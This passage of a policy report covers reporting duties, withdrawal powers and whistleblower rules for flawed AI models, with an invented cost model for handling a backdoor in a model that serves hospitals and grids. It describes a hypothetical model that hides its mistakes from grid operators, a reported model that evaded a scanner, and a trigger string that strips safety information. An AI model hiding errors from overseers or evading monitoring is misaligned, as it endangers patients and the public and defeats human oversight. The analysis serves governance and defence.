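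Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a separate duty to investors. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure, initially for up to 30 days, if disclosing the incident would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

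The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), adds no duty to report. It directs officials to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can work together to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not extend the clearinghouse to jailbreaks, backdoors or misaligned behaviour in the models themselves.

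| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A high-risk system breaks the rules or is dangerous | Immediately | Operators, plus authorities if it is dangerous | Not automatically |
| AI Act, Article 73, little effect before December 2027 | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure disruption | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No |
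| AI Act, Article 55, in force | Serious incident with one of the largest models | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No |
| NIS2, through national laws | Significant incident at an operator | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report | National cyber authority or response team | Only if the authority decides to publish |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report | National response team, the EU's cybersecurity agency and affected users | Not automatically |
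| SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | California's emergency office, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | No, apart from anonymous yearly totals |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | New York's financial regulator, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | No, apart from anonymous yearly totals from 2028 |
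| CIRCIA, not final by 10 November 2026 | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 or 24 hours | CISA | No |
| SEC rule of 2023 | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | Investors | Yes |
| Clearinghouse under the June 2026 order | Software vulnerability | None, since reporting is voluntary | Clearinghouse | Not specified |

Almost every required report goes to a government body. None of the AI laws would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia sooner about the Medicare breach, because they do not require a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agent has broken into its systems.

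### Who can order a withdrawal

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the Act to request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The July amendments also let the AI Office order a company to withdraw an AI system if the company built both the system and the model inside it. A company that doesn't comply can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover per day of delay, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting, but it can skip this step in an emergency.

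The amendments leave the AI safety components of power grids and water systems to national authorities, so this power does not cover them. Those authorities can also order a system withdrawn, but generally only if it breaks the Act's requirements. Until December 2027, an authority might find a grid system dangerous but have no broken requirement to cite.

No American agency has a general power to withdraw an AI model. The June order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, when officials wanted Fable 5 off the market, they used export controls.

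Regulators of particular industries have stronger powers, though mostly over operators. Bank regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order power companies to take protective measures, which could include disconnecting a model. By law, such an emergency must involve an attack or a solar storm, so this power could cover a backdoor that an attacker was about to use, but probably not a misaligned model that was dangerous by itself.

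The government can also stop using a model in its own hospitals and offices. Branch, of the campaign group Public Citizen, argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that federal agencies must do so when new evidence reveals risks they can't adequately reduce. He was writing about sexualised images made with xAI's model Grok, but his argument from procurement rules would apply equally to a backdoor. Agencies were still using Grok when he wrote, so having this power evidently doesn't ensure that they will use it.

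For most flaws, an order to operators is better than an order to the developer, because it can stop the system's use in prescribing while allowing its use in billing. But an industry regulator may never hear of the flaw. California's emergency office and attorney general are allowed to pass reports to other agencies, but they don't have to.

Contracts can also make it harder for a developer to withdraw an AI system. The June memorandum, which Just Security quotes, opposes letting companies disable AI systems that national security staff depend on. It also covers material changes made without the government's knowledge and approval, and it proposes contract terms as one means of enforcement. A developer bound by such a term might need permission even for an urgent repair.

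### A misaligned model that has harmed nobody

Suppose a developer finds that its model, which advises power-grid operators, sometimes hides its mistakes from them so that they will keep following its advice. The power has stayed on, nobody has been hurt, and nobody has attacked the model.

Article 20 would require the developer to act as soon as it had reason to think the model broke the Act's rules on accuracy or human oversight. But the article does not yet apply in December 2026, and a model already in use may remain exempt after 2027. Article 73 would not apply even if it were fully in effect. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance counts "unexpected behaviors" as a possible malfunction. However, a malfunction becomes a serious incident only when it leads to one of the listed harms.

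The duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 does not cover this case either, for the same reason. But the code of practice could oblige a signatory to revise its risk report for the AI Office after a discovery like this, if hidden mistakes count as a systemic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether they do.

The cybersecurity rules are mostly written for cases involving an attacker or a compromised system. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply because nobody is exploiting a vulnerability. NIS2 covers incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that have, so a power company might have to report if the model had already corrupted its data. CIRCIA and the SEC rule both apply only if there is a cyber incident. A listed developer that knows one of its models has misbehaved should still be careful about describing misbehavior to investors as a future possibility.

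California and New York come closest with their fourth kind of incident, which requires deception but no injury. However, the law refers to deception of the developer, and this model deceived grid operators. If it had also hidden its mistakes from the developer's monitoring, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. It might for a model that influences a power grid, but it probably would not for the long-running OpenAI model that evaded a scanner to look for other people's contest entries.

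Both laws also exclude deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is reasonable because developers run such tests constantly and would otherwise have to report every time one elicited deception. But a developer that must report deception it finds by chance in ordinary use may have no duty to report the same behaviour if it finds it through careful testing.

The law generally requires disclosure only after an incident. The main exceptions are Article 20, which is postponed, a voluntary code, and the deception clause, which is narrow. Requiring a report on every flaw would be impractical, because the word "flaw" covers everything from a lethal backdoor to a rude answer, and regulators could not read all the reports. Medical-device law avoids this problem by requiring reports of certain repairs. An American manufacturer that corrects or removes devices to reduce a risk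 to health must tell the FDA within ten working days, even if the devices have hurt nobody. A similar rule for AI models in critical infrastructure would make it illegal to repair a dangerous flaw without telling a regulator, but would not require a report on every odd output.

### Protection for people who report

If the company won't report the flaw, the engineer may consider reporting it herself. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

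The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover disclosures to reporters. An engineer who tests models for safety might qualify, but a sales representative who hears about the flaw from a hospital would not. The danger must also be catastrophic, and a string that removes allergies may not meet that standard. Other California law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but leaving a known flaw in a model is often legal.

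New York legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An employee can still report to the state as a member of the public, but the Act won't protect her job if her employer finds out.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it protects reports of breaches, and because the Act's high-risk rules have been postponed, much of what they prohibit is not yet a breach.

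Outside researchers can face prosecution or a lawsuit. The American law against computer hacking doesn't clearly distinguish testing from intrusion. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop private companies from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers someone testing a model for misaligned behaviour instead of a security hole. Section 4 of the June executive order directed prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, and it doesn't mention researchers.

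Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without permission, provided that they report promptly to the national cybersecurity agency, do no more than they need to and don't publish without the agency's consent. The last condition takes away the threat of publication, which is what made Project Zero's deadlines work. Most researchers elsewhere rely on a developer's promise not to sue, which covers only the tests that the developer chose to allow.

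### Confidential or public reports

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The summary will contain only anonymous totals, so a hospital won't be able to tell whether they include a report about its own model.

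The case for confidentiality is strongest for jailbreaks and triggers, which attackers could use. Companies may also report more candidly if they don't expect their account to be published right away. Since the developer is usually the only one who knows whether an event met the legal definition, a law that makes reporting harmful to the developer gives it a reason to decide that the event did not.

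The case against telling only the regulator is that nobody outside can see whether it acts. In the Guidant case, the FDA already had a report of a death but began its inquiries only after a newspaper story. Other developers also can't check their models for a flaw they haven't heard of.

The SEC rule shows that a report can be partly public, because a company can disclose that an incident happened and what it affected without explaining how to repeat it. For critical infrastructure, the more urgent problem is that the state laws don't require anyone to tell the operators. Legislators could fix this without making any report public by requiring developers to warn affected operators when they report to the state, as Article 20 will for high-risk systems. Developers should write these warnings assuming that attackers will read them too.

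## A worked decision: a hidden backdoor in a model used by hospitals and power grids

The law leaves most of this decision to the developer, so the engineer's company needs a way to compare its options. The example below and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the model that writes discharge summaries also drafts power companies' switching plans, the step-by-step instructions that control-room staff follow to connect and disconnect lines. The string that removes allergies from the summaries also removes safety limits from the plans. The engineer is sure the string works but does not know whether anyone else has it.

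Four quantities describe her company's choice:

- *L* is the harm done if somebody triggers the flaw.
- *h* is the chance that this happens in any one week.
- *w* is the harm done each week by going without the model.
- *T* is the number of weeks the repair takes.

*L* and *w* need the same unit. Here one unit is roughly one serious injury.

Quiet repair leaves the model running for *T* weeks. The chance that nobody triggers the flaw in that time is (1 − *h*)^*T*, so the expected harm is *L*(1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*). Withdrawal removes that danger but causes *wT* of harm.

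Let *L* be 1,000, *h* 0.5% and *T* eight weeks. Going without the model costs 30 a week if operators have no replacement, and 3 a week if they have a tested fallback.

| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Quiet repair, if the secret holds | 39 |
| Quiet repair, if the secret may leak | 135 |
| Withdrawal without a fallback | 240 |
| Withdrawal with a tested fallback | 24 |
| Publishing the string while nobody is protected | 570 |

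Quiet repair is much better than withdrawal without a fallback, but worse than withdrawal with one. When *h* is small, the loss from quiet repair is about *LhT*, so withdrawal is better roughly when *LhT* exceeds *wT*, that is, when *h* exceeds *w*/*L*. The length of the repair cancels out because both losses grow in proportion to it.

In the example, *w*/*L* is 3% a week without a fallback and 0.3% with one. Weekly chances this small are easier to judge when converted to yearly ones. A weekly chance of 0.5% is about 23% a year. If there is no fallback, the company should withdraw the model only if it thinks an attack within the year is at least about 80% likely. With a fallback, the threshold is about 15%.

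If the operators could have a fallback ready in two weeks, the company should leave the model running until then and withdraw it for the remaining six weeks. The loss would be about 28, compared with 39 for quiet repair over all eight weeks.

### If the secret gets out

The estimate of 570 is based on the assumptions that publishing the string raises *h* to 10% a week and that every operator keeps using the model as before. If operators switch the model off when they hear the news, the harm is that of withdrawing it, 240 or 24. Publication is therefore most dangerous when attackers learn of the string before operators can act.

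A secret can also leak. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this each week, and *h* rises to 10% from the week after a leak. The chance of a leak early enough to matter is only about 30%, but it raises the expected harm of quiet repair from 39 to 135. The length of the repair now matters too, because doubling it from four weeks to eight triples the expected harm, from about 45 to 135.

The company can reduce the expected harm from 135 to about 71 by deciding in advance to switch the model off as soon as the string leaks. After a leak, *h* is 10%, well above the 3% at which withdrawal makes sense even without a fallback. The rule works only if somebody is watching for a leak and has the authority to act at any hour.

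### A flaw that no outsider can trigger

Suppose instead that the model is misaligned. It sometimes omits safety information because of a tendency learned in training, and outsiders cannot trigger the omissions. If *h* is still 0.5%, the harm from quiet repair is 39 whether or not the secret leaks, and the harm from publication is no more than 39 even if every operator ignores it. If operators respond by checking the model's work and catch half of the dangerous omissions, the harm from publication falls to about 20.

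The main argument for secrecy then no longer applies. The company might still want a day or two to divide up a shared fallback, so that users don't all rush to it when they hear the news, but it has no good reason to stay silent for eight weeks.

### How sure the company has to be

The engineer is uncertain about *h*, but other discoverers may have seen only a suspicious pattern and be unsure whether there is a flaw at all. If the flaw is real with probability *p*, the expected harm from quiet repair is multiplied by *p*, while the expected harm from withdrawal stays the same.

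With a tested fallback, withdrawal is better when *p* exceeds 24/39, or about 61%. The threshold falls to 18% if the secret may leak, and to 4% if the suspected trigger is already public. Without a fallback, withdrawal is worthwhile only if the trigger is public and *p* exceeds 42%. These thresholds are somewhat too high, because they are calculated as if a false alarm kept the model out of use for the full eight weeks. A company that could settle the question in one week of tests would lose only 3 units by using the fallback during that week.

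Evidence of misalignment tends to build up gradually. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5 for signs that people are losing control of AI systems. At level 1 the signs appear only in research, at level 2 in isolated cases in ordinary use, and at level 3 in a consistent pattern across several deployments. Measurable harm appears at level 4. A developer could decide beforehand what to do at each level, such as requiring human approval of every switching step at level 2. But the levels mostly reflect how common and advanced the behaviour is. A single case in a grid control room may justify a stronger response than a hundred cases in a shopping assistant, so the developer would still need an estimate of *L*.

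### What it costs to go without

The whole comparison depends on *w*, and the evidence for *w* is indirect. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each machine by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage at hospitals using scans of their internet-facing systems, which the researchers were already running to look for signs of ransomware.

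They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients. These included fetal monitoring, medical images and the portals where staff read patients' records. In the scans that timed recovery, 58% of services were back within six hours and about 8% took more than two days.

Tully and colleagues observed from outside, so they could not tell whether staff had coped well with paper, and they did not count injured patients. Their study shows how widely one supplier's mistake can spread, but it cannot provide a value for *w*. An outage that disables the records themselves should do more harm per day than the loss of a model that summarises them. But a hospital can't postpone operations for eight weeks as it can for a day. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the same outage, cites figures showing that hospitals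 work under emergency procedures for an average of more than 24 days after a successful cyberattack, at a cost of $10 million. That is about $3 million a week, over less than half of the eight weeks in the example.

The removal of Anthropic's AI model Claude from American defence systems in 2026 lasted for months. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep Claude out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused them and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nobody had discovered a backdoor. A federal judge struck down the Pentagon's ban in August (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but an appeals court sided with the Pentagon a month later (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

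Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February and allowed six months for removal. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March that gave commanders 180 days. The memo offered exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative, and only to units that submitted a plan for reducing the risk. Officials were to remove the technology from the most critical systems first, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

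The deadline later moved from 27 August to 2 September, and then to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) attributes the last change to a second, nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days. The Air Force took until 21 May to pass the order on, in a document of less than a page. Contractors also had trouble working out where they used Claude, because software companies build on one another's products.

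Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean news article (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The removal had taken about seven months.

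Accounts of the harm conflict. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that some staff were searching large datasets by hand in Excel in March, and the head of a contracting firm thought that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir makes Maven, the military intelligence software that had used Claude, and Sankar credits its commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models, so he had reason to describe the change as painless. Michael also praised the replacements but conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and neither he nor Sankar gave measurements.

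Both accounts may be accurate for different months. A source close to Palantir says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another is simple. Security approvals and rebuilding the work around the model take much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes and miss the different ones the new model makes. If so, *w* starts high and falls. If it started at 30 and halved every week, the total over eight weeks would be about 60, a quarter of the 240 in the table.

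The Pentagon's timetable also shows that operators can count on a *w* of 3 only if they tested a fallback beforehand. The Pentagon needed seven months, and the repair in the example takes two months, so a hospital that starts looking for a replacement when the warning arrives may still be looking when the repaired model comes back.

### Measures short of withdrawal

The company can also restrict the model without removing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out five kinds of restriction a developer could place on a model it hosts: on who uses it, how often they use it, what it can do, which tasks it serves, and whether it runs at all. In 2023, developers had little experience of withdrawing models. Microsoft had removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta had removed its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone could come to depend on either.

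Some of these measures work better than others against this backdoor. Capping the number of requests per hour would do little, because a single referral letter containing the string can trigger it. The company can filter out the known string and also stop the model from carrying out tasks by itself, so that a grid engineer has to approve each switching step. Restricting the model's uses removes most of the danger if the company chooses the right uses to restrict.

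O'Brien and colleagues emphasize allowlists, which let a developer cut off the public while still serving approved customers such as emergency services and energy companies. This makes sense when the danger is misuse by strangers. With a backdoor, however, it leaves the approved customers exposed, and they are the ones an attacker would target. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a model starts returning corrupted answers at night, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users, who keep receiving corrupted answers until staff work out the cause and shut the model down. The Pentagon did the opposite when it told officials to clear the nuclear systems first.

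The rule *h* > *w*/*L* applies to each use of the model separately, which allows a ranked withdrawal like the one for Takata's airbags. Suppose the totals in the example, 1,000 for *L* and 30 for *w*, divide like this:

| Use | *L* | *w* | Stop if *h* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plans, where engineers can write their own | 600 | 1 | 0.17% |
| Discharge summaries and prescribing, where staff can take over | 300 | 1 | 0.33% |
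| The same hospital work, where nobody can take over | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Billing, letters and maintenance forecasts | 20 | 8 | 40% |

At an *h* of 0.5%, the company should stop the model for the uses in the top two rows and keep it running for the rest. Going without it for those uses causes a harm of 16 over eight weeks, and the remaining danger adds about 4. The total of 20 is half the harm from quiet repair and a twelfth of the harm from complete withdrawal, even though nobody has built a new fallback.

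A partial withdrawal also makes a leak much less harmful. Under the same assumptions as before about the string leaking, the total rises only to about 30, compared with 135 when everything is still running.

### A staged plan

The company cannot stop these uses without telling the operators, and two thousand hospitals will not keep a secret. It can still withhold the string and describe only what goes wrong. If that description gave attackers enough of a hint to double *h* to 1%, the staged plan would cost about 24, still less than silence. A reasonable timetable looks like this:

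| When | Whom to tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | The executive who can withdraw the model, and a standing panel of outside experts | Block the string, save the logs and search them for earlier use |
| Day one | Power companies, record-software vendors and hospitals, then regulators and the national cybersecurity agency | Stop the uses in the top two rows, and have pharmacists check the summaries that continue |
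| Days two to seven | Operators that have not confirmed what they did, and developers whose models may share the flaw | Telephone the operators, and divide any shared fallback by task |
| End of week one | The public | Publish the symptom, the affected versions and the date when the repair is due |
| Week eight | Operators and the public | Restore the stopped uses if outside testers accept the repair |
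| 30 days after the repair | Everyone | Publish the string and a full account |

Power companies are called first on day one because they account for the largest part of *L* and there are few of them. The software vendors are next because one vendor can switch off the feature at hundreds of hospitals at once. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a similar order, with safety-critical customers ahead of ordinary ones, and suggest keeping the customer records needed to follow it. They also suggest that CISA could help operators of critical infrastructure move to their fallbacks.

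Searching the logs could change the plan. If the string has already turned up in real patients' records, somebody has probably begun using it, and an *h* of 0.5% is far too low. If *h* is above 25%, the company should also stop the hospital work that nobody can take over, and send its own staff or the spare fallback capacity there. The company can also use the logs to give each hospital a list of the summaries that may be missing allergies, so that it doesn't have to give hospitals the string to search for themselves. If a vendor holds the logs, the vendor will have to run the search.

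Holding the string back for 30 days after the repair gives other developers time to test their own models and gives hospitals that kept an older version time to move off it. If attackers are already using the string widely, the delay protects nobody, and the company should release the string at once so operators can screen for it.

At week eight, the pressure to declare the repair finished will be strong. O'Brien and colleagues call for an extremely high bar for restoring a model capable of catastrophic failure, and for outside auditors to be involved in the tests. They also advise developers to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee minimum uptime, since otherwise a company may restore a dangerous model to avoid a penalty. If the repair is late, the outside panel should decide whether the uses still running may continue, and for how long.

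Someone also has to be able to start all this quickly. O'Brien and colleagues borrow an idea from Toyota, where any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it. In their hypothetical case, the team leader on duty shuts the model down before dawn without waking the chief executive. The engineer should have similar authority to block a string and pause switching plans for a day. Executives should decide on anything longer.

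### When the developer ignores an outsider

Suppose an outside researcher finds the string, reports it, and hears nothing back. *T* is no longer eight weeks, because nobody has started work. Each week of silence adds about 5 units of harm, or about 230 over a year.

If she published everything to force the company to act, the repair took eight weeks, and operators did nothing to protect themselves, the expected harm would be 570, as much as from 168 weeks of silence. Publishing the string would therefore be the better choice only if the developer would otherwise leave the flaw in place for more than three years. A public description without the string is far less dangerous. If it raised *h* to 1% and led to the same eight-week repair, the expected harm would be 77, equal to that from 16 weeks of silence, and it would be lower still if operators stopped the dangerous uses.

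Her plan therefore starts with the people who can act without the developer:

1. On day one she reports the flaw to the developer, with the exact version and the number of trials and failures, and sends the same report to a coordinator such as CERT. The coordinator may have contacts at the company that she lacks, and can reproduce the omission.
2. After a week without a reply, she and the coordinator warn the record-software vendors, CISA and the regulators for hospitals and power. They also warn the information sharing and analysis centers, membership groups through which companies in an industry pass on security warnings. She need not know which hospitals use the model, because the centers can warn all their members.
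3. After 30 days she publishes a description of the symptom, the affected product and her results. She leaves out the string unless attackers already have it.

The company's plan reaches hospitals on the first day, while hers takes a week or more, mainly because operators have less reason to believe a stranger. But a hospital that puts the chance she is right at 20% would be wrong to dismiss her, because the threshold for switching was 18% with a tested fallback and a secret that may leak. Having a pharmacist check allergies is also less of a burden than switching. Confirmation from the coordinator should raise the hospital's estimate to near certainty without anyone publishing the string.

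### What the sums leave out

The formulas add up harm regardless of who suffers it. Suppose withdrawal with a tested fallback costs the company business worth 5 units a week, and the company expects to pay compensation for only a tenth of *L* after an attack. If it counts only its own losses, it will withdraw the model when *h* exceeds 5/100, or 5% a week. The threshold based on everyone's losses was 0.3%. A company can therefore do this calculation honestly and still leave the model running when *h* is more than ten times the level at which it should withdraw it. This is the strongest reason to have outsiders check the company's values for *w* and *L*.

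Expected harm is also the same for one disaster that injures a thousand people as for a thousand separate injuries. A regulator may reasonably want to do more to avoid the disaster, since it could overwhelm the hospitals treating the injured. In this example, the same string threatens power and hospitals together, and a blackout would disable many of the computers that a hospital's fallback runs on. An attack on both could do more harm than the sum of the rows in the table, so it makes sense to stop the switching plans even if *h* is somewhat below the threshold.

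The formulas also hold *h* constant, but whoever planted the backdoor has an incentive to use it sooner once a repair is coming. A warning to operators may also reach the attacker, which is a reason to stop the most dangerous uses on the first day instead of phasing them out.

Distrust is harder to quantify. Suppose operators eventually learn of half of all quiet repairs, and each discovery does 200 units of harm by making them slower to believe the developer's later assurances. The expected harm of quiet repair then rises from 39 to 139, which makes it far worse than withdrawal with a fallback, though still better than withdrawal without one. False alarms also do damage. Air Force Times reports that one federal agency's chief information officer planned to phase Claude out slowly, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle. A hospital that has switched off a model for a flaw that turned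 out not to exist may be just as slow to respond the next time.
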